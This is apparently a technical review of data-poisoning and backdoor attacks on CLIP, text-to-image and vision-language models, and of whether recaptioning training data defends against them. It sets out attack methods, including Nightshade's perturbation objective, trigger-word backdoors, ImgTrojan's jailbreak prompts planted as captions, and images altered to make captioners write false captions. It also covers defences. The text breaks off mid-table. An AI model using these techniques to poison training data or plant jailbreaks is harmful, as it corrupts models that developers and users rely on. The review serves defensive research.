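Wu and colleagues argue that mismatched-caption attacks fail because the captioner replaces the false caption with a correct one. They did not test this by recaptioning such poisons and training a model on the result, but they did measure the effects of the poisons and of generated captions separately. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 mismatched-caption poisons for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for one of those concepts, the model failed to draw it 83–92% of the time, depending on the dataset and the captioner. A model fine-tuned in a separate run on unaltered images with generated captions failed 10% of the time, compared with 9% for an unmodified model.

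Full replacement turns a mismatched-caption poison into an unaltered image with a generated caption, like the pairs in the benign run. The expected failure rate is therefore about 10%, although the comparison is imperfect because the benign run combined three captioners. A different result is unlikely, because changing the alt-text can't affect a captioner that receives only the image. An end-to-end test would mainly show how often the captioner makes the same error as the attacker's caption by chance, and whether the developer had removed the old text.

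The nearest tests on CLIP come from two defences that change which existing caption goes with each picture, without generating new captions. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) introduced the first, RoCLIP, in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of captions drawn from the training data. In every third pass over the data, it replaces each picture's own caption with the pool caption that the partly trained model scores as most similar to the picture. This works because the model initially scores a poisoned picture and its false caption as dissimilar. Early in training, a photo of a deer that the attacker captioned as a truck is usually closer to some other caption in the pool than to one about trucks.

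The RoCLIP experiments used 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions for training. Without a defence, 15 of 16 target photos got the attacker's label (93.75%), but with RoCLIP only two did (12.5%). The success rate of a patch backdoor fell from 78% to 0%.

Reassigning captions wasn't the only change, however. RoCLIP also crops and recolours the pictures at random, and swaps or deletes words in the captions. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, the researchers tested the two parts separately:

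| Defence | Targeted poisoning success | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 42.3% |
| Random changes to pictures and words | 12.5% | 0.33% |
| Reassigned captions | 0% | 0.67% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Either part alone stopped nearly all the backdoors, so the headline results can't be credited to the new captions alone.

Later tests of RoCLIP were less favourable. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, reran it on 1 million pairs and found that targeted poisoning still succeeded 56.25% of the time and a patch backdoor 11.72%. They may have used more poison than the original RoCLIP paper, but the amount is unclear because they give the share for targeted attacks as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. More poison can't easily explain the whole gap, because the original paper reported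 an attack success rate of 12.5% even with 1% poison, using a version of RoCLIP that reassigned captions every second pass.

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, OTCCLIP, also picks captions from a pool, but compares parts of the picture with individual words. If $S_{rw}$ is the similarity between region $r$ and word $w$, the cost of matching a picture with a caption is essentially

$$
\min_{T}\sum_{r,w}T_{rw}\,(1-S_{rw})
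$$

Here $T_{rw}$ is the amount of region $r$ that the method assigns to word $w$, with fixed totals for each region and each word. A caption has a low cost if its words match the different parts of the picture. This can reveal mismatches that a single vector for the whole picture would blur. On the same 1 million pairs, OTCCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0% and of the patch backdoor from 93.25% to 0%. Its worst result was a 6.25% success rate for targeted poisoning on a smaller dataset. ImageNet accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 9.6% for the undefended model, although both figures are very low compared with a full-sized CLIP's.

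These results make it plausible that full replacement works at least as well as RoCLIP and OTCCLIP against false captions. Both methods use the model being trained to choose captions, so the poison can affect the choice, and the pool they choose from can contain the attacker's own text. A captioner trained separately on clean data has neither problem. But RoCLIP still uses the original captions in two passes out of three, so its results are better evidence about mixing original and replacement captions than about full replacement.

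### Plausible captions and trigger words

A false caption has to be convincing only if something checks it. Yao and colleagues designed ToxicTextCLIP to write convincing ones, partly because attackers run out of existing captions to copy. In a collection of 1 million captions, more than half of the ImageNet labels had too few matching captions to supply 30 poisons each. ToxicTextCLIP deletes words from a caption to separate the object from its background, then judges whether the background suits the target label. The captions it generates are more fluent than typical web captions, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) of 409, compared with 755 for the originals.

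This way of choosing false captions helped the attack against RoCLIP. The attack succeeded for 17 of 24 target photos (70.83%), compared with 8 of 24 for an older method. The newer method shouldn't help against full replacement, because the captioner doesn't read the alt-text, but Yao and colleagues did not test recaptioning.

The same reasoning applies to their text triggers. To plant one, they took pictures of boats, gave them captions about other things, and added the trigger to the end of every caption. Since the rest of each caption had nothing to do with boats, the model learned to connect the trigger with boats. With 50 boat pictures and the trigger "Please return high-quality results", search queries ending in the trigger returned a boat as the top result 98.7% of the time. RoCLIP reduced this only to 91.2%. It did better against the nonsense word "zx", cutting the success rate from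 92.7% to 48.2%.

Under full replacement, the captioner gives an image of a boat a new caption describing the boat. The trigger never reaches the text encoder during training, so the encoder doesn't learn to associate it with boats.

An attacker could try to get "zx" back into the caption by painting it on the hull, since many captioners transcribe visible writing. The new caption might be "a white boat with 'zx' on its side". That would probably make a weaker trigger, because the caption also contains "boat" and the model would rely less on "zx". None of these experiments tested this attack.

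### Trigger words in image generators

Recaptioning can't stop some of the best-known caption triggers for text-to-image models, because the attacker trains the model. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) assume that the attacker fine-tunes and publishes a model, which the victim then downloads. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that adding a word such as "mignneko" to a prompt produced a picture the attacker had chosen.

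They trained on two kinds of example at once. Let $x$ be a normal picture with caption $c$, let $y$ be the attacker's picture, and let $c'$ be the same caption with the trigger added. The model $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy version of each picture, written $x_t$ or $y_t$, and training lowers

$$
\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2+\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,c')\rVert^2
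$$

The second term is the ordinary training loss for the pair $(y,c')$, so in principle an attacker could publish such pairs on the web and wait for a developer to train on them. Replacing every caption would stop this version of the attack, because no captioner would caption a picture of a cat "mignneko". But Chou and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight, so the model trained on one poisoned example for every clean one. Their results don't show that the attack would work with the much smaller share of poisoned examples that a web attacker could supply.

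*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares this attack with two others. The first, Rickrolling, alters the text encoder so that a character resembling an ordinary letter changes the meaning of the prompt. The second uses Textual Inversion, which teaches a model a new concept from a few pictures, to tie the phrase "beautiful car" to four photos of a chow chow dog. This attack does rely on mismatched pairs, but the attacker supplies them directly to the fine-tuning process. Recaptioning the original model's training data would not affect any of the three attacks.

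Chew and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the training captions. Before the prompt reaches the model, their defence replaces words with synonyms or translations and adds small spelling errors, which can break up the trigger. This reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0% for Rickrolling and Textual Inversion, and from 99–100% to 28–30% for VillanDiffusion. A developer who downloads a model needs a defence of this kind even if the model's makers captioned their data carefully.

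### Harmful prompts as captions

A planted caption can also be an instruction. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (*ImgTrojan*, 2024) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by replacing some of the captions in the models' fine-tuning data with jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak prompts are written to make a model ignore its safety rules. After training, the attacker shows the model a poisoned picture and asks for a description. The model responds with the jailbreak prompt, which is then in the conversation when the attacker asks for something harmful.

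The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5, an open model, on 9,198 pictures. With 92 poisoned captions, the model gave harmful answers to the more effective of two jailbreak prompts 83.5% of the time, and with a single poisoned caption it did so 60% of the time. A model fine-tuned on clean data gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time. For the other prompt, the rate was 28.1% with 92 poisoned captions and 0% with one, so the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

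If the developer recaptions the pictures before fine-tuning, descriptions of what they show replace the jailbreak prompts. But GPT-4V had already generated captions for this dataset, and the researchers swapped in the jailbreak prompts afterwards. The attack assumes a shared dataset where anyone can upload image-caption pairs, so a developer who trusts a dataset because its captions are supposed to be machine-generated would still be exposed.

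### What mixing leaves behind

Many developers keep some alt-text, from 5% for DALL-E 3 to 80% or more for some CLIP models. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 poisoned images with false captions, and the developer trains for 32 passes. On each pass, the developer chooses afresh for each image, using the original caption with probability $p$ and the generated caption otherwise. On average, training uses a false caption $1{,}000\times 32\times p$ times, and the share of poisoned images that appear with their false caption at least once is $1-(1-p)^{32}$.

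| Mixing ratio $p$ | Uses of a false caption, out of 32,000 | Poisons that appear with it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 6,400 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 16,000 | Almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 25,600 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 32,000 | 100% |

Even at 5%, the total is as high as for 50 poisons in a dataset with no recaptioning, and Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with three. At 80%, the developer removes only a fifth of the attacker's influence by this measure. The total also depends on the number of passes, and a model that sees each picture only once would use 50 false captions at $p=0.05$.

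The attack can still fail when the model sees false captions, because the truthful captions compete with them. At $p=0.05$, the statue photo appears with a caption about statues 19 times as often as with one about cats.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much this helps. The lowest possible CLIP loss comes from a model that scores each pair by how much more often the image and text occur together than they would by chance. For an image $i$ and a text $t$, that score is $\log\big[P(t\mid i)/P(t)\big]$ plus a constant. The statue photo has a cat caption with probability $p$ and a statue caption with probability $1-p$, so the model prefers "cat" if

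$$
\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{statue})}
$$

where the right-hand side compares how common the two kinds of caption are in the whole dataset. At $p=0.05$, the attack works only if statue captions are more than 19 times as common as cat captions, which seems unlikely. At $p=0.8$, it works unless cat captions are more than four times as common as statue captions. The same condition applies to a patched photo of a dog that the attacker wants labelled "banana". So an attacker facing a low mixing ratio should choose a rare false label and a common true one. Real models don't reach this ideal, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.

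Text-to-image models work the other way round, from the caption to the picture. When a user asks for a cat, the attacker's statues compete with real pictures of cats, and truthful statue captions don't directly affect the result. If $m$ poisons compete with $n$ real cat pictures, and both kinds of caption for the real ones mention cats, then the statues' share of the training examples for "cat" is

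$$
\frac{pm}{n+pm}
$$

If a training set has 1,000 poisoned images and 5,000 real pictures of the targeted concept, the poisoned images are 17% of those captioned as that concept. Assuming the new captions are correct, recaptioning lowers this share to 9% when 50% of the original captions are kept, as for Stable Diffusion 3, and to 1% when 5% are kept, as for DALL-E 3.

The attacker's success may fall more slowly than that share. When Wu and colleagues used 25 fine-tuning images with false captions per concept instead of 125, the success rate fell from 95% to 58%. In another of their experiments, it fell from 84% to 60% when the share of the attacker's images that received a false caption dropped from 99% to 38%. Both experiments used a small fine-tuning dataset and altered images that fooled the captioner, so the exact numbers may not carry over to mixing with alt-text.

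RoCLIP's results on CLIP are mixed. In the small experiment, reassigning captions in one pass out of three stopped every targeted attack, even though the model trained on the false captions in the other two. By the formula above, a ratio of two thirds should have favoured the attacker in many cases. This suggests that occasional truthful captions can protect a model more than their share implies. But Yao and colleagues' attack still succeeded 71% of the time against the same defence, so a developer who wants to keep 80% of the alt-text can't count on recaptioning the other 20% for protection.

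Keeping only the alt-text that scores well on CLIP similarity would remove the crudest false captions, but an attacker can write captions that pass this test. Tao and colleagues added each picture's true caption after the jailbreak prompt, and 78% of the resulting pairs passed a threshold of 0.3. A caption that passes can then appear in every pass, as if $p$ were 1 for that picture. But adding the true caption also reduced the stronger prompt's success rate from 83.5% to 17.1%, or to 48.6% when the true caption came first.

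### When the captioner reads the alt-text

Alt-text-conditioned recaptioning gives the attacker a way to influence the new caption. Let $r$ be the probability that the captioner repeats the attacker's false claim. If the developer also keeps the original text with probability $p$, then training uses a false caption for a poisoned picture with probability

$$
p+(1-p)\,r
$$

A developer who trains only on the new captions has $p=0$, but if $r$ is 10%, 100 of the 1,000 poisons still have a false caption. If the developer generates one caption per picture and keeps it, those 100 pictures have a false caption in every training pass.

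The value of $r$ probably depends on what the attacker writes. A captioner given a picture of a bronze horseman is unlikely to call it a cat just because the alt-text does. It is probably much less likely to reject a wrong species, place or personal name, which it often can't check against the picture. An attacker would therefore have better prospects of making a model confuse two similar birds, or two towns, than a statue and a cat. The alt-text could also contain instructions to the captioner, much like the planted prompts in ImgTrojan.

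The closest measurement is Xu and colleagues' test with alt-text from random pictures. It shows that wrong alt-text affects the caption, but not how often the caption repeats a specific false claim. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues tested a captioner that reads alt-text. A direct test would be fairly easy. The developer could write false alt-text for a few thousand pictures, run the captioner, and count how many of the new captions repeat the false claim. ToxicTextCLIP would be a good source of false text because it generates captions meant to be believable.

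### Captioning before or after the download

Full replacement also depends on the captioner and the downstream model receiving the same image. The expired-domain attack exploits the gap between when a publisher finalizes the caption and when a developer downloads the image.

A developer can close that gap by downloading the images first and then captioning the saved copies. A swap still changes which pictures are in the dataset, but it doesn't pair an image with a false caption.

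Developers are vulnerable to the original attack again if they download images from a published list of addresses and train on the ready-made captions supplied with it. This is an inference, because Carlini and colleagues ran their experiment with ordinary web captions, but the method does not depend on who wrote the captions. Generated captions might even make the attack easier, since they describe images more consistently and in more detail, which makes suitable targets easier to find.

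The same thing can happen within one company if it stores only the captions and downloads the images again for a later model. Keeping the images avoids the problem, as does publishing a hash of each captioned file. If neither is possible, the developer can use CLIP to score how well each downloaded image matches its supplied caption, then recaption the poor matches. Scoring takes much less computing time than captioning. It should catch an unaltered photo of a statue described as a cat, but an attacker who can alter the pixels may be able to raise the score.

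## Poisoned images that survive a correct caption

Recaptioning removes false text, so it does not stop clean-label poisons, whose captions are already true. A good captioner will write much the same caption, which leaves the attack unaffected.

### The patch on real bananas

Suppose the banana attacker pastes the patch only onto photos of bananas instead of photos of beaches and dogs. The captioner writes "a bunch of bananas on a wooden table" for one and "a monkey peeling a banana" for another. Every caption is true, but the patch still always appears with the word "banana".

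To see how this differs from the original attack, suppose the training set has 1 million image-caption pairs, 1,000 captions mention bananas, and 300 images carry the patch.

| Pictures with the patch | Who writes the caption | Share of patched pictures captioned as bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Random photos | Attacker | 100% |
| Random photos | Captioner | About 0.1% |
| Photos of bananas | Captioner | 100% |

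A patched picture is 1,000 times as likely as an average picture to have a banana caption if the attacker writes the captions or patches only pictures of bananas. If the attacker patches random photos and the captioner describes them, a patched picture is no more likely than average to have a banana caption.

The clean-label version is weaker than the original attack, though, because its images contain real bananas as well as the patch. When a patched photo of a beach is captioned "a banana", CLIP gives the pair a low similarity score, which leads to a large training update, and the patch is the only part of the image that can account for the caption. A half-trained CLIP already matches a photo of real bananas fairly well with a banana caption, so learning about the patch reduces the loss by less.

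This fits the results from Huang and colleagues, whose clean-label poisons did slightly worse than false captions against ResNet-50 despite a dose seven times as large, and mostly failed against a vision transformer. If success depends on the poison's share of the data, matching that dose (0.07%) in a dataset of 400 million pairs would take 280,000 pictures of bananas. So even where full replacement doesn't stop the patch attack, the attacker needs considerably more poisoned images.

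Recaptioning may also help this attacker slightly. A banana photo with the patch might have the alt-text "healthy breakfast ideas", and replacing that with "a bunch of bananas" gives the model one more example of the patch paired with the word the attacker wants.

### If the captioner mentions the patch

A detailed caption might mention the patch, as in "a bunch of bananas with a small checkerboard in the corner". If the dataset also contains images of chessboards and tiled floors with "checkerboard" in their captions, CLIP can link the patch to that word and rely less on the link to bananas.

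But the attacker's patch still appears only with bananas, so the false link remains. A user classifying a patched photo of a dog will give CLIP labels such as "dog" and "banana", but probably not "checkerboard", so even a weak link to bananas might decide the result. I expect that mentioning the patch in the caption would weaken the backdoor but not reliably remove it. This is an inference from how CLIP trains, and Huang and colleagues did not test it.

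An image generator should benefit more. It learns what to draw for a given caption, so if the captions mention the checkerboard, it can learn to draw one only when a prompt asks for it. If the captions leave it out, the generator learns to include the checkerboard in pictures of bananas.

The developer can also search for captions that mention the trigger, since hundreds of captions about bananas and checkerboards would stand out in a word count. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a trigger that captioners tend to leave out, such as faint stripes over the whole picture.

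### How Nightshade turns a true caption into poison

Unlike the patch backdoor, Nightshade needs no trigger and spoils the results of ordinary prompts. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues present it partly as a way for artists and companies to deter others from training on their work without permission. People downloaded the app 250,000 times in the first five days, so pictures altered with it are probably already on the web.

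To make a model draw cats when a user asks for dogs, the attacker takes three steps:

1. Collect real photos of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs.
2. Use an open image generator to make a set of pictures from the prompt "a photo of a cat".
3. Match each dog photo with a different cat picture, then change the dog photo slightly until the image generator's encoder gives both nearly the same features.

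For a dog photo $x$ and a cat picture $x^a$, the third step looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$
\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}-b,\;0\big)
$$

Here $F$ is the encoder. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and $b$ is the largest difference allowed, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.07. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding $b$.

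A person sees the result as a photo of a dog with a caption about a dog. The image generator, however, trains on features close to a cat's, paired with the word "dog", so the image and caption are mismatched for the model even though the caption is correct.

Models poisoned with 200 Nightshade images per concept failed to draw the requested concept in more than 84% of attempts, compared with under 8% for clean models. Simply putting false captions on pictures took about 750 images to reach an 85% failure rate on models that had already been trained. For a model trained from scratch, the number of Nightshade images needed was proportional to the amount of clean data about the concept, averaging 2% of it. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean images.

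### What happened when the researchers recaptioned everything

In 2023, Shan and colleagues also tested recaptioning as a defence. They replaced the caption of every training image with one generated by BLIP, an open captioner, and trained two models on the original images with the new captions. One was a diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The other was SDXL, which they updated with 100,000 pairs from LAION. The attack success rate fell by less than 6% on both models.

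BLIP often named the poisoned concept or something related to it, so the new captions had the same effect as the old ones. Shan and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn. Most captioners are built on models that learn to match images with text, and these respond mainly to high-level content such as objects. An image generator's encoder learns to reconstruct pictures, which may make it more sensitive to fine detail. A change computed to mislead the generator can therefore have little effect on the captioner.

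Their test of a filter based on image-text similarity supports this explanation. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs, the filter caught 89% of ordinary mismatched-caption poisons but only 47% of Nightshade's. By that measure, many of the altered dog images still matched captions describing dogs.

The recaptioning result is limited evidence about BLIP because the attack used so many poisoned images. Shan and colleagues used 300 per concept to test defences. In a separate experiment on SDXL, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with 300 images, 96% with 200 and 85% with 100. BLIP could therefore have written captions that were useless to the attacker for a third of the poisoned images without much effect on the attack. The similarity filter removed nearly half of the poisoned images, and success fell by less than 4%.

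The attack would also have worked with captions that were only roughly right, because poisoning "dog" also damaged the results for closely related words such as "puppy". With 200 images, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the nearest concepts. With 50 images and no defence, it succeeded 70–80% of the time, so a test with 50 images would better measure how much protection recaptioning gives.

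It isn't clear how well Nightshade would work against today's captioners, but greater accuracy alone is no reason to expect them to stop it. A better captioner is more likely to write "dog" for a picture of a dog, which is what the attacker wants. Shan and colleagues suggest that the defence depends on a captioner that extracts the correct text from poisoned images, but "dog" is already correct to a person. The caption "a cat" would neutralise the poison because it matches the features that the generator trains on. Relying on a captioner that mistakes the dog for a cat would be risky, since an attacker could also use its mistakes to plant false captions.

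Other researchers had less success with Nightshade. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that using the same cat picture as the target for every poisoned dog image made the model reproduce that picture whatever else the prompt said. When they used varied cat pictures, the attack either failed or badly reduced image quality. They show example images but report no success rates, whereas Shan and colleagues report measurements for 121 concepts. Still, Jang and Choi's results are a reason to want an independent replication before treating Nightshade's numbers as typical.

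### Logos that nobody asked for

Jang and colleagues propose an attack in which the attacker takes a good set of captioned pictures, uses an image-editing model to blend a logo into them, and uploads the result to a site where people share datasets. The attack uses no adversarial perturbation and leaves the captions unchanged. An image generator fine-tuned on this data adds the logo to its pictures even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

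Poisoned images can work even with correct captions because the model learns whatever the pictures have in common. In a first experiment, researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained a particular toy, with captions that didn't mention it. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated, including one from the prompt "a cozy campfire scene".

The main experiments used SDXL fine-tuned on either 3,000 pictures from a Midjourney dataset or 78 tarot cards. They tested eight invented logos, using new prompts that didn't contain the word "logo". When every training picture had the logo, it appeared in 45% of generated pictures for the Midjourney data and 40% for the tarot cards. The rates were 26% and 21% when half the training pictures had the logo, and 10.5% and 14% when a quarter did.

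An attacker who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset can reach shares like these, but one who controls 0.01% of a web scrape can't. Jang and colleagues also tested two versions of the attack that need fewer poisoned pictures. In one, they added the phrase "4K, high quality" only to the captions of pictures with the logo. In the other, they put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. The table shows how often the logo appeared when a prompt used the phrase or the word "backpack".

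| Share of pictures poisoned | Phrase added to captions | Logo only on backpacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% |

Without a defence, the two versions work about equally well at low doses, but recaptioning should affect them very differently. It removes the added phrase, as it does any other caption trigger. In the other version, the link between "backpack" and the logo remains, because an accurate captioner will still write "backpack" for a picture of a backpack. This version works the same way as the banana attack and has a much higher success rate for a given share of poisoned data, although the models and training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

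The backpack attack might fail if the captions also mentioned the logo. Suppose a share $r$ of the backpack pictures have the logo, and the captioner mentions it in a share $d$ of those. Among the backpack pictures whose captions don't mention a logo, the share that contain one anyway is

$$
\frac{r(1-d)}{1-rd}
$$

If a quarter of the backpacks have the logo and the captions never mention it, the logo appears in 25% of the backpack images whose captions omit it. If the captions mention the logo in nine out of ten images that show it, this share falls to about 3%, and a plain prompt for a backpack should rarely produce the logo. If every backpack has the logo, the share stays at 100% unless every caption mentions it.

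Jang and colleagues did not test captions that name the logo. However, they trained their own editing model on each logo with captions that named it, and could then get the model to produce the logo by using its name in a prompt. So a model can learn to associate a logo with its name, but they don't report how often that model produced a logo when the prompt didn't ask for one.

A captioner may also not mention a logo blended into a busy scene. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge pictures one at a time and warned it that some were manipulated. It rejected the poisoned pictures only about as often as it wrongly rejected unaltered ones. A captioner's task is easier in one respect, because it can mention a logo without finding it suspicious. Long captions are probably more useful than short ones, which have little room for details such as a logo on a backpack.

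Showing GPT-4o several pictures at once worked better because the repetition made the logo easier to notice. Once the model had detected the logo in one picture, it consistently found the logo in later ones. Combining four pictures into a single image often revealed the attack but still missed some poisons. Jang and colleagues give examples of this defence but no detection rates, and they consider it too expensive for routine use. Counting repeated descriptions across a recaptioned dataset would be cheaper, but it works only if the captions mention the logo.

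### Attacks on models that describe images

The same kind of poisoning works on vision-language models, which matters for developers who train one on recaptioned data or use one as a captioner. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) altered photos of Joe Biden so that a model's image encoder gave them features like those of Donald Trump photos. The altered photos still looked like Biden and were captioned as him, but a model fine-tuned on them learned to call Trump "Joe Biden". With about 50 poisoned images alongside 3,500 clean examples, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A similar attack to make a model confuse two car warning lights succeeded more than 80% of the time.

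Recaptioning might weaken Shadowcast, because its captions do more than describe the image. The researchers first generated a caption with a vision-language model, then had a language model rewrite it to mention "Joe Biden". A developer's captioner might write only "a man in a dark suit", which wouldn't teach the model the wrong name. In another version, which made a model describe junk food as healthy, the rewritten captions explained why the pictured food was good for you. The researchers warn that without this emphasis the poison can be much less effective. They did not test recaptioning, but their poisons survived JPEG compression in three of four tasks.

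*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the captions unchanged and uses a diffusion model to blend features of a picture containing the trigger into an ordinary-looking one. After training, a model shown a photo of people with the trigger describes dogs instead. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 84–88% of the time on four vision-language models in an image-captioning task, while earlier clean-label methods stayed below 15%. With 2% poisoned, it succeeded about 60% of the time on one of the models.

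Guo and colleagues found that several standard backdoor defences failed against CBV, but they did not try recaptioning. Its effect would depend on whether a captioner describes the altered pictures the same way their original captions do. That seems likely for the examples they show, which look natural, but CBV can change the main subject of a picture quite freely.

### Removing the poison from the images

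If the harm is in the pixels, the obvious defence is to clean them. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) does this for Nightshade and for Glaze, an earlier tool that protects an artist's style from imitation. Anyone can download these tools, so the researchers used them to make as many poisoned examples as they needed. LightShed learns to recognise the added perturbations, detects them in new pictures and removes them.

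It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, a developer would miss one poisoned image in 5,000, far too few for Nightshade to work. The developer could then caption the cleaned image and train on the pair as usual.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on known tools. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a PhD student, describes the first step as checking for known poisoning techniques. Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognise several kinds of perturbation, so a small variation may not be enough to escape it. But if an attacker keeps a new method private, the developer has no examples to learn from.

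Protection tools also change in response to removal methods. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that Glaze's makers released version 2.1, which was more resistant to removal, after researchers found ways to strip the tool's perturbations. The GLEAN researchers then trained a new remover on that version, with promising results.

A perturbation detector is also poorly suited to visible additions, such as a patch or a well-drawn logo. These are ordinary parts of the picture, and removing one would require knowing that it doesn't belong there. A perfect score on a test set doesn't guarantee one at web scale. If LightShed wrongly flagged only 0.01% of clean images, that would be 100,000 images in a dataset of 1 billion.

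Detecting Nightshade and removing it have opposite effects for artists. Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it, because developers who discarded the flagged pictures would not train on them. LightShed removes the poison from the pictures, so developers can train on them.

### Cleaning a trained CLIP model

A developer who finds out too late can try to remove a backdoor from the finished model. Singh, Croce and Hein (2026), in *Perturb and Recover*, do this by fine-tuning CLIP on 250,000 clean pairs, a tiny fraction of its original training data. Their method pushes the model's vectors away from their old positions while the usual CLIP loss keeps images and captions matched:

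$$
L = L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbf{1}[S_{\text{img}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{img}}+\mathbf{1}[S_{\text{txt}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{txt}}\Big)
$$

$S_{\text{img}}$ is the average squared distance between the old and new vectors for the same images, and $S_{\text{txt}}$ is the same for text. Each indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 until the distance passes the threshold $\tau = 2.15$, after which the push stops. For vectors of length one, a squared distance of 2 means a right angle, so the new vectors end up pointing in quite different directions from the old ones.

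In principle, a model could achieve this by rotating all its image and text vectors together, which would leave every match between them unchanged, including the one between the trigger and "banana". The argument for the method therefore depends on its results, which vary a lot with the trigger. This table shows attack success rates on ImageNet for two types of image encoder.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | Vision transformer, before | Vision transformer, after |
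|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 99.8% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 50.1% |
| Faint stripes over the picture | 95.6% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles over the picture | 85.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 15.9% |
| The word "Watermarked" | 95.6% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 37.3% |

The method had little success, since the backdoor still works half the time, but it nearly always beat CleanCLIP, an earlier approach that relies on heavy distortion of the training images. With CleanCLIP, the striped patch attack on the vision transformer still succeeded 86.8% of the time. Raising $\tau$ removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy.

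After cleaning with 500,000 computer-generated training pairs, the striped patch worked only 3.7% of the time on the vision transformer, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.8% to 48.0%. Even at the standard setting, accuracy usually fell by 4 or 5 percentage points. A CLIP model with no backdoor lost about as much, so a developer who cleans a model as a precaution can expect a similar loss.

Singh and colleagues did not test clean-label poisons, which is the largest gap for a developer who recaptions. They planted all these backdoors with false captions, and replacing every caption should already have stopped those. Their method might still work on clean-label poisons, because it changes the model without needing to find the poisoned data, but it needs a clean set for fine-tuning. When the researchers let 50 pictures with faint stripes into that set, the backdoor's success rate after cleaning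 was 10.7% instead of 0.1%. Clean-label poisons would be harder to keep out because their captions look right, which is an argument for using computer-generated pairs despite the loss of accuracy.

The method also works only on CLIP-style models. If an image generator has already trained on Nightshade images, Shan and colleagues saw few options beyond going back to an earlier version of the model.

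## Images altered to make the captioner write a false caption

In adversarial mislabelling, an attacker alters an image so that the captioner describes something that isn't there. Clean-label poisons leave the caption true, but here the developer's own pipeline writes a false one, so discarding the alt-text doesn't help.

### A statue with a caption about a cat

Suppose an attacker wants an image generator to draw statues when a user asks for a cat. Posting statue photos with the alt-text "a cat" achieves nothing under full replacement, so the attacker instead changes the pixels of each photo very slightly. A person still sees a statue, but the captioner writes something like "a grey cat sitting on a stone step". The developer then trains on a picture of a statue with a caption about a cat, the kind of pair that recaptioning was meant to remove.

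The attack works because the language model in a captioner receives only the output of the image encoder $F$, never the picture itself. If $x$ is the statue photo and $x^a$ is a picture of a cat, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$
\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_k|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel value } k
$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the two outputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the pixel budget, the most that any colour value may change. If the two outputs are nearly the same, then every possible caption has nearly the same probability for both pictures:

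$$
P(t\mid x+\delta)\approx P(t\mid x^a)
$$

The language model therefore describes the cat picture, and the attacker never has to interfere with the language model itself.

Nightshade uses almost the same calculation, but with the image generator's encoder instead of the captioner's, so the attacker has to know or guess how the generator represents pictures. An attacker using adversarial mislabelling needs to know only the captioner, which is often a public model. Images poisoned this way should also work against generators of any design, since a statue captioned as a cat is mislabelled whichever generator trains on it.

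### How often the captioners wrote the false caption

Wu and colleagues tested this on three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, which developers have used to caption training data for image generators. They took pictures from two collections of more than 500,000 images each, LAION Aesthetics and Photo-Concept-Bucket. For each collection, they chose 25 pairs of concepts from the 100 most common and altered pictures of one concept to get captions about the other. They limited the change in each colour value to 16/255 of its range, or about 6%.

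A picture counted as mislabelled only if its caption named the false concept, did not name the real one, and had higher CLIP similarity to the target picture than to the original photo. By this standard, "a statue of a cat" would count as a failed attack. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and how well the false captions later poisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Captioner | LAION Aesthetics: mislabelled | LAION Aesthetics: poisoning success | Photo-Concept-Bucket: mislabelled | Photo-Concept-Bucket: poisoning success |
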